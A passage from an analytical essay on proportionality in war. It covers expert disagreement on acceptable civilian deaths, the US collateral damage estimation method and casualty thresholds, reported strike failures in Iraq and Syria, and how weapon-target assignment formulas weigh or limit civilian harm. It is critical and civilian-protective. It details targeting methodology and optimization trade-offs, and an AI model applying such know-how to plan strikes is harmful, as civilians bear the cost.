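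The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) also argues that legality depends on each attack and on what the people deciding could reasonably know at the time, although people cite the ratio of civilians to fighters killed in a whole war as proof that an army was restrained or brutal. A low overall ratio can hide an attack that killed many civilians. If 99 attacks in open country kill one fighter each and no civilians, and another kills one fighter and 30 civilians, the overall ratio is only 0.3 civilians per fighter.

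Judging each attack separately sets no limit on total civilian deaths. If each strike is expected to kill three civilians, and three is not excessive for any of them, then 1,000 strikes are as lawful as 10, even though they are expected to kill 3,000 civilians. A tool that produces acceptable strikes faster raises the total without breaking the limit on each attack.

In 2000, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in the *Kupreškić* case that when repeated attacks all fall in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, their cumulative effect may show a breach. The committee that reviewed the NATO bombing was sceptical and argued that attacks which are lawful one by one do not become a crime merely by adding up. Both positions can be right, since the judges had doubtful attacks in mind and the committee had lawful ones. The treaty also requires "constant care"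 to spare civilians in military operations, a broader term than attacks. This duty gives a commander some reason to watch the running total of civilian harm, but no rule turns it into a limit on that total.

The boundaries of an attack are also open to argument. When they ratified the treaty, several states, including Britain and Germany, declared that the advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. The two bridges in the earlier example show why this is reasonable. Destroying either one alone achieves nothing, so if the strikes were assessed separately, there would be no advantage to weigh against any civilian deaths. Assessed together, they might be justified. But an attacker can broaden what counts as one attack until the advantage looks large. In a program that handles targets one row at a time, the data format already defines each target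 as a separate attack.

### Do experts agree on what is excessive?

If trained people gave similar answers about proportionality, a programmer could infer *k* from their answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested for such agreement in *Unreliable Protection*. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* lists the participants as 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in law or the ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 U.S. citizens. The researchers asked them how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two military scenarios.

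De Wijze and colleagues used three tests of reliability. *Sensitivity* means that answers change when something relevant changes, such as the importance of the target. *Robustness* means that irrelevant features don't affect the answers. *Convergence* means that different experts give similar answers. Academics and officers, unlike the lay participants, did well on sensitivity and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group reached reasonable convergence on how much harm is acceptable.

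Tolerance for civilian casualties also varied by nationality. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer than American officers did, and that the level of agreement within each group differed widely between Americans and non-Americans. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, had hoped that experts would supply the multiplier relating military value to permitted deaths, but concluded, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient."

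Averaging the answers would not solve this, because the decision can depend on whether a program uses the median or the mean, and the law gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose five experts would accept at most 2, 4, 8, 15 and 40 civilian deaths in a certain strike (invented figures), and the strike is expected to cause 10. A program that uses the median, 8, would reject the strike, while one that uses the mean, 13.8, would approve it. The same objection applies to the casualty thresholds that armed forces set for themselves, although it is weaker when a threshold only determines whether a strike goes to a higher commander, not whether it is lawful.

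The experiment is limited evidence about real targeting. Two written scenarios can't cover the range of strikes in a war, and a staff that discusses a case with its lawyers may agree more than strangers filling in questionnaires. Officers also usually have to accept or reject a particular plan rather than name a maximum, and people who would name very different maximums can still agree to reject a plan that exceeds all of them. The good results on sensitivity suggest that experts can often tell which of two attacks is harder to justify, even when they disagree about the limit. A program could use such rankings to warn a commander that a plan is worse than others, but not to certify that a plan is acceptable.

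Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, responds to the results by emphasizing procedure, meaning how carefully a force examines an attack beforehand and investigates it afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the study, expresses doubt that experts can give practical guidance on the numbers and proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person acting. A conscientious commander could act on either suggestion, but neither provides a value for *k*.

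### Moral demands beyond the law

Some people think soldiers owe civilians more than the law requires. Suppose a ground raid on the command post would kill no civilians but cost an expected two soldiers' lives, while the bomb would kill six civilians and no soldiers. The law lets a commander consider the safety of the force when deciding whether the raid is feasible. It doesn't set a rate of exchange. A designer who wrote the moral question as a formula would minimize

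$$\text{civilian deaths} + \lambda \times \text{soldiers' deaths},$$

and the raid would win whenever λ is below 3.

Bohrer and Osiel discuss rival answers to this question in *Proportionality in Military Force*. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who wrote on military ethics in Israel, argued that a state should put its soldiers' lives ahead of those of enemy civilians outside its control, which implies a high λ. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that an army should fight as if the civilians around the enemy were its own citizens. On their view, soldiers must accept some extra risk because they create the danger. Conscription complicates this argument because drafted soldiers did not choose that risk, though neither did the civilians.

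Public opinion in the United States falls between these positions. *Not Just a War Theory* finds that most Americans would risk soldiers' deaths to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, and accept fewer civilian deaths when the target matters less. Their answers are still heavily biased towards protecting American soldiers. A survey can't settle what is right, but these results suggest that a tool that ignored civilians would not reflect what most Americans want.

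Governments can also adopt rules stricter than the law as policy, and withdraw them just as easily. In 2022 the Pentagon began the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which required deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were, as Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted against the advice of senior officers, that U.S. forces have since killed hundreds of noncombatants, and that the Pentagon may restore part of the programme. The treaty and customary law did not change. Any additional civilian deaths that resulted from ending the programme are better explained by deliberate policy than by a badly written objective.

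## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

Any formula for proportionality or precautions needs a value for *h*, the civilian harm an attacker expects. US military staffs estimate it through collateral damage estimation (CDE). The fullest public description is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The edition now in force is classified, so some details may have changed.

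### Five levels and a circle

The method starts with a distance, the *collateral effects radius*, which combines the reach of a weapon's main effects with the likely errors in aiming it and in locating the target. The analyst measures this distance outwards from the target and searches the resulting hazard area for homes, schools, canals and anything else civilian. The analysis has five levels, and each of the first four gives a result of "low" or "high".

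| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the American inventory | Almost any weapon |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The same warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target | That warhead with that setting |
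| 5 | The weapon from the earlier levels, with an estimate of casualties | Depends on the casualty threshold |

If the hazard area contains nothing civilian, the result is "low" and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst goes up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon normally shrink the hazard area. Targets that civilians also use go to level 5 regardless. The restrictions have military drawbacks, because guided weapons may be scarce and a buried explosion may damage the target less.

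At the first three levels, the edge of the circle marks the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood just outside it, each with a 9% chance, the strike would seriously wound 1.8 of them on average and still be rated "low". Some of the method's other conventions are conservative. For example, the radii are based on the least accurate guidance system for each warhead, and the Joint Chiefs round them up.

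At level 5, the analyst estimates casualties, which include the injured as well as the dead. For each building in the hazard area,

$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected floor area in square feet}}{1{,}000} \times d \times c,$$

where *d* is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, taken from a regional table or from recent intelligence. The factor *c* is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the circle and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. Suppose 4,000 square feet of an apartment block lie inside the circle and *d* is 5 at night. The estimate is 5 casualties if the block stays in the outer half, but 20 if one corner crosses into the inner half, although the danger has hardly changed. A program that minimized this number would learn to keep buildings just beyond the line. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts never to present the figure as a precise count.

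Analysts repeat the calculation for day, night and special events such as market days. If only one estimate is within the threshold, they restrict the strike to that time. This probably explains the night-only instruction on the Tripoli target card. Any threshold from 12 to 249 casualties would produce that instruction.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several limits of the method. It assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence nobody can reliably predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition at the target, because analysts cannot measure or predict them consistently. Tank guns, machine guns and many of the guns and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target need no formal estimate.

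Urgent strikes get less analysis. American controllers and aircrews may make a quick "field" estimate, usually spoken. Goździewicz (2024) explains in *Targeting in the Russian-Ukrainian War* that, under NATO doctrine, a commander in a firefight makes only a basic, unwritten estimate. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published Azmat Khan's investigation of the American air war against the Islamic State (ISIS), reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Khan found that the overwhelming majority of strikes in the campaign were arranged within minutes or hours, and that staffs often judged the risk to civilians from a video feed.

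The Joint Chiefs' list of exclusions does not include lasting loss of water, power or hospital care, but the calculations barely account for it. Analysts must look for public health hazards (the examples given are floods, uncontrollable fires and toxic releases) and treat civilian power lines as protected objects. But if damage to a line is unavoidable and nothing else civilian is nearby, the strike still rates "5 Low". A level 5 estimate counts people in or near the damaged structures, so damaging an empty substation adds no one to the count, even if a hospital across town depends on it.

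In *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), Geairon argues that such knock-on effects have caused the most severe humanitarian harm from attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Electricity companies already use software to predict how one failure leads to others, and Geairon thinks similar models could show a commander how long an outage would last and which hospitals it would affect. These models would depend on data that is unreliable in wartime. People improvise repairs and use informal supply routes that no database records, and a model that omits these can miss serious harm. Better software could add the missing term to *h*, though with a large margin of error.

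The most important omission concerns the target itself. The method's first question is whether someone has positively identified the target, and the Joint Chiefs make this somebody else's job. The analyst only confirms that it has happened. After that, the estimate covers the people around the target, and counts those inside it only in special cases, such as buildings that civilians also use or places where the enemy holds human shields. If *p* is the chance that the identification is right, the expected harm is

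$$p\,h_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{wrong}},$$

and the analyst normally reports only $h_{\text{right}}$. Suppose a staff is 90% sure that an isolated house is an enemy headquarters, but if the staff is wrong, a family of 12 lives there. The estimate is zero, while the expected harm is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 people. This term is unlikely to be a small correction, since a footnote in the instruction states that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. A tool that minimized the estimate would be minimizing a proxy, the harm that a weapon's effects would do to bystanders if everything the staff believed about the target were true.

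### Casualty thresholds

At level 5, the analyst compares the estimate with a casualty threshold, which the U.S. military called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Defense Daily traces these thresholds to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone operations cell at the time, recalls watching the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walk to a car with four people around him. A lawyer at U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, objected that the four might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Several months later, the command held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten says the limits were meant to give commanders an answer to the lawyers, so that if the limit was six and there were four civilians, the strike could go ahead.

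For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. The limit also depended on the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

In the Joint Chiefs' definition, a threshold for estimated civilian harm determines who must approve a strike. Leaders in Washington must approve strikes with estimates above it unless they have delegated the decision. An estimate below the threshold doesn't make a strike lawful. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an attack on a single sentry would kill 4 civilians. The local commander doesn't need higher approval, but must still judge whether the harm is excessive, and should refuse to attack.

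Commanders have not always used the numbers this way. In Gersten's account of the conference, an estimate below the limit counted as permission. Officials told Khan that they would discard a target if the estimate was above the limit, so such an estimate was in effect a ban. Review can also be a formality. As a deputy commander in the war against ISIS, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Gersten said Austin always replied, "do what you see best".

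A programmer who turned the threshold into a constraint, *h* ≤ 5, would remove the commander's second judgment. The program would allow the attack on the sentry, and it would treat plans expected to kill no civilians and plans expected to kill five as equally acceptable. If the threshold were kept as a trigger for review, the program would have to stop and send any plan above it to a person, and plans below it would still need a separate check.

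Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily in 2021 that the department had stopped using these thresholds in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. But the Joint Chiefs' general targeting manual of September 2018 still referred strikes above a regional limit to Washington. Rules of engagement are often secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether numerical limits survive under another name.

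Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thinks thresholds are valuable because they force officials to discuss how many civilian deaths they would accept before a campaign begins. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, sees strong evidence that lower thresholds lead to fewer civilian deaths. Less intense fighting may explain part of that pattern, since it makes low thresholds easier for governments to accept. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that the zero threshold went far beyond what the law required and gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

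Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, makes the more basic criticism that a limit is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate it applies to. His team had to rely on old census figures, so halving the limit would not have protected people whom the census missed.

### Predictions and outcomes

In principle, it should be simple to measure the accuracy of the estimates by comparing predicted with actual civilian harm in a random sample of strikes. A 2018 study that Defense Daily quotes found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data", although a Joint Staff study had recommended such calibration in 2010. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, points out that calibration could also help commanders by showing where the method overestimates harm and rules out strikes unnecessarily. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updates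 the method using weapons data and analysis of strikes, and that isolating the effect of one tool is impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Lewis strongly disagrees. No comparison of predicted and actual harm across a random sample of strikes appears to have been published since.

The best public substitute is Khan's analysis. Through information requests and lawsuits, the *Times* obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others, and in 35 of the credible cases they found both the exact place and surviving witnesses. Khan identified four recurring failures, which could occur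 together:

| What went wrong | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of casualties in the files | Share of casualties at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military took civilians for fighters | 4% | Not given | Nearly a third |
| The military failed to detect civilians | About a fifth | Slightly less than a fifth | Nearly three-quarters |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half | 10% | Not given |
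| The strike caused a secondary explosion | Not given | Nearly a third | Half |

The estimate excludes three of the four failures by design, and the fourth comes from bad inputs. The gap between the files and the site visits also matters, because a staff that tried to correct its method from the files alone would concentrate on people walking into the frame and largely miss misidentification. Analysts who had mistaken a family for fighters on video were unlikely to notice the mistake by watching the video again, and investigators interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the 1,311 cases.

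An estimate of civilian harm can be wrong even after weeks of preparation. In March 2016, planners were considering a strike on a suspected chemical-weapons plant in Mosul. Surveillance video showed ten children playing near the target. Officials classed the children as "transient", meaning present only by day, and concluded that a night strike would not harm them. A representative of the U.S. aid agency USAID objected that parents would be unlikely to let children stray far, so the families probably lived at or near the site. The military overruled the objection, and the strike killed all 21 people at a family dinner. The calculations may have been correct, but they assumed that no civilians would be in the building.

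The June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, is closer to a fault in the objective. The Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs, accepted only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. According to Khan, American specialists changed the munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths. The files that The Intercept (2022) examined list a shed as the only civilian structure at risk. The explosives in the factory then blew up, killing as many as 70 people, according to the military's investigation. The chief of targets wrote afterwards that nobody could have predicted the size of the blast.

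This defence is reasonable about the size of a secondary explosion but weaker about the risk of one. Secondary explosions are an obvious risk at a bomb factory, and Khan judged that the military could have foreseen one in at least half of the relevant strikes at the sites visited. Because analysts could not calculate the effect, they in practice treated it as zero, much as nuclear planners had done with fire. The specialists then searched for a plan that scored zero on a measure that left out the main hazard. A smaller bomb could reduce the blast from the weapon but did little about the explosives already in the building.

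The estimate can also affect which weapon staff are willing to use. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul killed more than 100 civilians sheltering in the building. The US military attributes the high death toll to explosives that ISIS had planted. Defense Daily reports that staff made no informal estimate just before the strike because the snipers were within 65 metres of Iraqi troops and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. There were versions of the bomb designed to cause less collateral damage, but the strike director said the cell usually kept them for places such as schools, mosques and hospitals. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike had he known how many people were inside.

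The analysis is good evidence of how estimates fail but weak evidence of how often, because the files cover only strikes after which someone reported harm. Successful predictions are mostly missing. Suppose staffs predict zero casualties for 1,000 strikes and are right about 950 of them. An archive of complaints would contain only the other 50, and the method would look wrong every time. The sites that reporters could reach were not a random sample either.

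Total deaths are in dispute too. Airwars has counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's actions against ISIS, while the coalition has admitted 1,437. At the sites where the military had not relied on earlier ground investigations, Khan found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as it had acknowledged. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, the military thought its strike might have killed between 7 and 24 civilians, but Khan documented more than 120 deaths. Anyone who calibrated the method against official counts would therefore probably be using figures that are too low.

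Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, replied to the *Times* that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world" and that the military investigates every credible case. He said that ISIS fighters hid among civilians and often used them as human shields, and that a strike's legality depends on the information reasonably available beforehand. Urban accepted that confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, "is a real concern". The Pentagon's inspector general had reviewed the targeting process in 2021 and found it sound. Urban is right about the law, but a strike can be lawful even if the estimate of civilian harm was inaccurate.

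Better estimates might not reduce the total harm. Lewis told Khan that the military uses precise weapons more to make strikes it would previously have ruled out, such as those in city streets, than to lower the risk of strikes it would have made anyway. If a more accurate method halves the expected deaths per strike and commanders then approve three times as many strikes, total expected deaths rise by half.

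### Who checks the estimates

A joint technical group on munitions produces the hazard radii, Oak Ridge National Laboratory helps with the population tables, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the regional commands identify places for the no-strike lists. Trained analysts in the commands then use this data to make the estimates. All of this existed before the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, so the estimates did not stop when the programme ended in 2025.

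It did remove much of the effort to correct them. Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, had ordered a plan in January 2022, weeks after Khan's articles appeared. The plan, published that August, called for specialists on the civilian surroundings of targets, measures against misidentification and confirmation bias, and a common system for recording harm. These proposals closely match the main weaknesses in the files. Congress also wrote the programme's research centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in December 2022.

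Garlasco told Defense Daily in 2021 that the broader practice of civilian harm mitigation had replaced casualty thresholds. If he is right, the United States gave up its numerical limits in 2018 and dismantled much of their replacement in 2025, though the Pentagon may restore part of it.

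## Civilian harm as a weight, a limit or a first priority

With an estimate of civilian harm in hand, even a rough one, a programmer can add it to the assignment formula in several ways, and the same estimates can then lead to quite different plans. Suppose target B in the two-target example stands next to a clinic, and staff expect these civilian deaths:

| | On A | On B |
|---|---|---|
| Large weapon | 1 | 8 |
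| Small weapon | 0 | 1 |

If the deaths from separate shots simply add up, the nine plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Value destroyed | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large on B, small on A | 12.8 | 8 |
| Large on A, small on B | 12.6 | 2 |
| Both on A | 9.8 | 1 |
| Large on A only | 9.0 | 1 |
| Small on A only | 8.0 | 0 |
| Both on B | 5.52 | 9 |
| Large on B only | 4.8 | 8 |
| Small on B only | 3.6 | 1 |
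| Fire nothing | 0 | 0 |

The standard formula selects the plan in the top row, which destroys 0.2 points more than the plan below it and kills six more people. The formula has no term for deaths, so it would select the same plan even if that plan killed 800 people instead of 8.

Charging for weapons doesn't help. In Norkin's models the cost of a shot depends only on the weapon, and the top two plans fire the same weapons. Harm depends on the weapon and the target together, so it needs its own set of numbers, $h_{ij}$. It can still enter the formula in the same two ways as weapon cost, as a subtracted term or under a limit:

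$$\max_x \; v(x) - w \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_{ij} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_x \; v(x) \ \text{ subject to } \ \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le H.$$

Here *v(x)* is the expected value destroyed, *w* is the weight of one death in value points, and *H* is a limit on total deaths. A programmer can also rank the goals, so that the program minimizes harm first and considers value only among the plans that remain. Applied to the example, these rules give:

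| Rule | Plan chosen | Value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.01 | Large on B, small on A | 12.8 | 8 |
| Weight of 0.1 | Large on A, small on B | 12.6 | 2 |
| Weight of 3 | Small on A only | 8.0 | 0 |
| Limit of 10 per strike | Large on B, small on A | 12.8 | 8 |
| Limit of 5 in total | Large on A, small on B | 12.6 | 2 |
| Limit of 1 in total | Both on A | 9.8 | 1 |
| Harm first | Small on A only | 8.0 | 0 |

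Computing time is probably not why harm is left out. Norkin's test problem has 14 targets, 65 weapons and 347 inequality constraints, and a laptop solved it in about 0.2 seconds. A limit on total harm would add one constraint to the 347.

### A price for each death

If the program subtracts a weight of *w* points for each expected death, the top two plans score 12.8 − 8*w* and 12.6 − 2*w*. They tie when 6*w* = 0.2, so the program switches to the less harmful plan once *w* exceeds 1/30. When *w* exceeds 2.3, it fires only the small weapon, at A. No weight prevents that shot, because the staff expect it to kill nobody.

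The plan stays the same for any weight between 1/30 and 2.3, a 69-fold range, so two people who disagree widely about how much weight to give a death could still agree on the plan. But the range depends on the estimates. If the staff had expected four deaths from the large weapon at B instead of eight, the program would not switch to this plan until the weight passed 0.1.

A weight also trades deaths against target value at the same rate in every strike, unlike a limit on each strike. A limit of five deaths per strike would allow five deaths for a target worth 1 point but rule out six for a target worth 100. Anyone who prefers the 12.6 plan to the 12.8 plan on these estimates has already judged that six deaths outweigh 0.2 points, though many people find it repugnant to put a number on a life. Whether the law permits doing so is a separate question.

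A higher target value can cancel a weight, as it cancelled the penalty for hitting a school in the earlier example. If B is worth *V* points, the program sends the large weapon there when

$$V > 5 + 30w.$$

At a weight of 0.1, if B's value is raised from 6 to just over 8, the plan that kills eight people scores highest again. How well a weight protects civilians therefore depends on the target values, and whoever enters them may never have seen the weight.

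Choosing plans by weight can also miss a reasonable option. Sending both weapons to A destroys 9.8 points and kills one person. This plan is on the Pareto front, because every plan that destroys more also kills more, and every plan that kills fewer destroys less. *Computing the Pareto Front by Polynomial Elimination* (2026) explains that each choice of weights gives one point on the front, but no weight gives this one. At low weights the 12.6 plan scores higher, and at any weight high enough to rule that plan out, firing only the small weapon scores higher than both. A commander who would accept one expected death but not two would want the 9.8 plan, but would never see it if analysts produced the options by varying the weight.

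### A limit on deaths

A limit of 10 per strike changes nothing in the example, because the worst single strike is expected to kill eight civilians. A limit of 5 on the whole plan excludes all three plans that send the large weapon to B, and the program chooses the 12.6 plan. Under this second limit, the program cannot assign the large weapon to B, however high a value someone enters for B.

Raising the limit step by step also reveals the plan that no weight selects. The best result is 8.0 points with no expected deaths allowed, 9.8 with one and 12.6 with two. It stays at 12.6 until the limit reaches eight, when it rises to 12.8. Allowing the first expected death adds 1.8 points, the second adds 2.8, and the next six together add 0.2. A commander can judge those figures without first deciding how many points a life is worth.

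But a limit gives the program no reason to go below it. Harm appears only in the test of whether a plan is allowed. Between two allowed plans, the program always prefers the one with the higher value, even if it is higher by a millionth of a point and the plan kills several more people. Suppose the small weapon has a second setting that raises its kill probability on B from 0.60 to 0.61 and the expected deaths there from 1 to 4. Sending the large weapon to A and using the new setting on B scores

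$$10 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0.61 = 12.66,$$

with five expected deaths. Under a total limit of 5, this plan replaces the 12.6 plan, at a cost of three more deaths for 0.06 points.

Combining a weight with a limit fixes this. With a weight of 0.1 and the limit of 5, the plan with the new setting scores 12.16 and the original scores 12.4. The weight penalizes expected deaths even below the limit, and the limit holds even if someone inflates a target value. The designer must then justify two numbers instead of one, and neither will be more reliable than the estimates, which aren't precise enough to distinguish 4.9 expected deaths from 5.1.

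### Putting harm first

Under a strict ranking, no gain in value can justify any increase in harm. In the example, two plans cause no harm: firing nothing and firing the small weapon at A. The program picks the second because it destroys more.

The order of the goals matters a great deal. Dirik, a Turkish Air Force officer, ranked military effect first in a thesis on strike planning at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology. Dirik's model finds the most efficient strike plan and then, without giving up any of that efficiency, minimizes the cost of aircraft and weapons plus the distance flown. If civilian harm replaced cost in such a model, it would only break ties between equally efficient plans. No other plan ties with the 12.8 plan, so that plan would win despite its eight deaths.

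Ranking harm first has the opposite problem, because it reacts to tiny differences. If the estimate for the small weapon at A rises from 0 to 0.01 deaths, the best plan is to fire nothing. Some people would welcome that. In practice, though, an estimate of zero often means only that nobody detected any civilians, so a strict ranking would favour striking the places analysts know least about over places where they have looked carefully and found one person.

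One repair is to treat small differences in deaths as ties. If the program picks the highest-value plan among those within one death of the minimum, it sends both weapons to A. Another repair is to require a minimum military result and minimize harm among the plans that achieve it. If the requirement is 12 points, the program picks the 12.6-point plan, with two deaths, but raising the requirement to 12.7 makes it pick the 12.8-point plan, with eight deaths.

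Minimizing harm alone can also waste military effect for no benefit to civilians. Suppose the program has to destroy at least 9 points. Two plans do this with one expected death, one destroying 9.0 points and the other 9.8, and a program that only minimizes harm might return either. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), a control engineering paper, calls a plan *weakly* Pareto optimal if no other plan is better on every goal at once. The 9.0 plan is weakly but not fully Pareto optimal, because the 9.8 plan destroys more value with the same expected deaths. Choosing the plan with the most value among those tied for least harm solves the problem.

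### An early study of the trade-off

Steven Dillenburger's 2012 dissertation, also at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, is an early formal treatment of these choices for air strikes. Dillenburger found little earlier work that treated a strike as a problem with several goals. The dissertation's program chooses where to aim at a single military target. Aiming slightly to one side, called offset aiming, makes a weapon less likely to destroy the target but may spare a school on the other side.

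Dillenburger set up the problem in three ways, using weights, a limit on harm, or a minimum chance of destroying the target (lethality). In the main example, 20 civilian objects surround the target in a square 100 metres across. *Collateral risk* is the sum of each object's chance of destruction multiplied by the value planners assign to the object. Every object here has a value of 1, so the risk is the expected number of objects destroyed. A school would count as much as a shed, however many people were inside. When destroying the target counts for as much as saving three objects, the best aimpoint gives a lethality of 69% and a risk of 1.41 objects. Requiring only 50% lethality and then minimizing risk lowers the risk to 1.04.

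The results depend heavily on how the program models damage. In the simplest model, a weapon destroys everything inside a circle and nothing outside it. Dillenburger compared this model with three in which the danger fades with distance, using 100 simulated scenes with the weapon aimed straight at the target. Relative to the average of the other three, the simplest model overstated lethality by 37% and understated collateral risk by 51%.

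A simple case shows why the all-or-nothing model underestimates the risk. Suppose one model predicts that a weapon destroys everything within 10 metres, and another predicts that it destroys half of everything within 20 metres. Along any straight line out from the explosion, both predict the same total damage. But the larger circle has four times the area, so if the objects are evenly scattered, the second model predicts that twice as many are destroyed. Dillenburger proved that, for randomly scattered objects and weapons with the same lethal range, the all-or-nothing model never predicts more collateral risk than two of the three alternatives.

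These percentages compare models with each other, not with damage from real strikes. Dillenburger attributes the all-or-nothing model to the official method of collateral damage estimation, but the official circle extends to a distance where a serious wound is unlikely, while the simulated circle stops at the weapon's lethal range. The official method could therefore understate the risk by much less than 51%, or not at all.

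Different aiming rules were tested on another 100 scenes. Compared with aiming straight at the target, limiting collateral risk to 0.2 objects and then maximizing lethality reduced the risk by 64% and lethality by 21%. Requiring 80% lethality and then minimizing risk reduced the risk by 29% and lethality by 12%. Dillenburger calls the first rule "collateral first", but it isn't a strict ranking, because the program will accept any risk up to 0.2 objects for a little more lethality.

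There are two reasons to be careful with the 176% figure. Dillenburger writes that official policy already allows offset aiming at later levels of review, but the comparison assumes it allows none, so a new rule would gain less where staff already aim to one side. The test also uses the all-or-nothing damage model, which the dissertation recommends abandoning.

The average loss of lethality also obscures some odd solutions. In one scene, the limit moved the aimpoint almost 27 metres from the target, although the weapon had a lethal range of 5 metres and usually landed within a metre or two of where it was aimed. The program had no option to hold fire, so it met the limit by choosing an aimpoint that would almost certainly have left the target intact.

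Changing the weapon can do more to reduce collateral risk than moving the aimpoint. In a scene with four options, replacing one weapon with a smaller and more accurate one cut collateral risk by 75% and lethality by only 10%. Dillenburger also considered firing two of the smaller weapons, each aimed to one side with a lethality just above 0.7. Together they would have about a 90% chance of destroying the target, with a collateral risk below 0.4, over 70% less than that of one larger weapon. The calculation treats the two shots as independent, so it may be optimistic. Still, some of the apparent conflict between military effect and civilian safety comes from considering too few options.

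A separate chapter deals with strikes in support of troops under fire. Dillenburger cites a count of 35 air strikes that killed civilians in 2007 and 2008, of which only two were planned in advance. In the model, a pilot unsure whether a building is a legitimate target can strike, leave or wait for another observation. If *p* is the chance that the target is legitimate, striking is better than leaving when

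$$p > \frac{c_s}{c_s + c_m},$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of striking an illegitimate target and $c_m$ is the cost of leaving a legitimate one alone. The weight on a mistaken strike therefore sets the level of certainty the pilot needs.

Dillenburger assumes that a mistaken strike and a missed target are equally bad, so striking is better than leaving whenever *p*, the probability that the target is legitimate, is above 50%, though waiting may be better still. If each observation is right 75% of the time and the pilot starts at 50%, one report that the target is legitimate is enough. If a mistaken strike is instead ten times as bad as a missed target, *p* has to exceed 91%. Two such reports raise *p* only to 90%, so the pilot needs a third, which raises it to 96%. These figures again assume that the observations are independent.

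Dillenburger thought that the estimation tools the U.S. Air Force then used "all seem to lack the optimization step". The tools estimated how much harm a strike would cause, but planners had to look for a less harmful strike themselves.

### Assignment models that count collateral damage

Some later models cover many weapons and many targets. Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016), in *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, reverse the standard formula. The plan must achieve a desired effect on each target, such as a certain kill probability. The algorithm then minimizes collateral damage and overkill, meaning any effect beyond the one desired, so an extra shot can make a plan worse.

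In the two-target example, suppose the commander wants a kill probability of at least 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B. Only the top two plans qualify. The 12.6 plan exceeds the requirements by a total of 0.1 and kills two people, while the 12.8 plan exceeds them by 0.2 and kills eight, so the 12.6 plan is better on both counts. If the commander asks for 0.7 on B, only the 12.8 plan qualifies, with its eight deaths.

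Bogdanowicz and colleagues report that the reduction in collateral damage clearly outweighs the extra overkill it requires. That conclusion depends on how much overkill someone would accept to avoid a given amount of collateral damage.

*Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets* (Bogdanowicz and Patel, 2015) applies the term "collateral damage" to "friendly or neutral entities", which includes the attacker's own forces. If the 2016 model uses the same definition, a plan could reduce its collateral damage by moving danger from friendly troops to fewer civilians. Counting everyone equally is morally defensible, but it isn't the same as minimizing harm to civilians.

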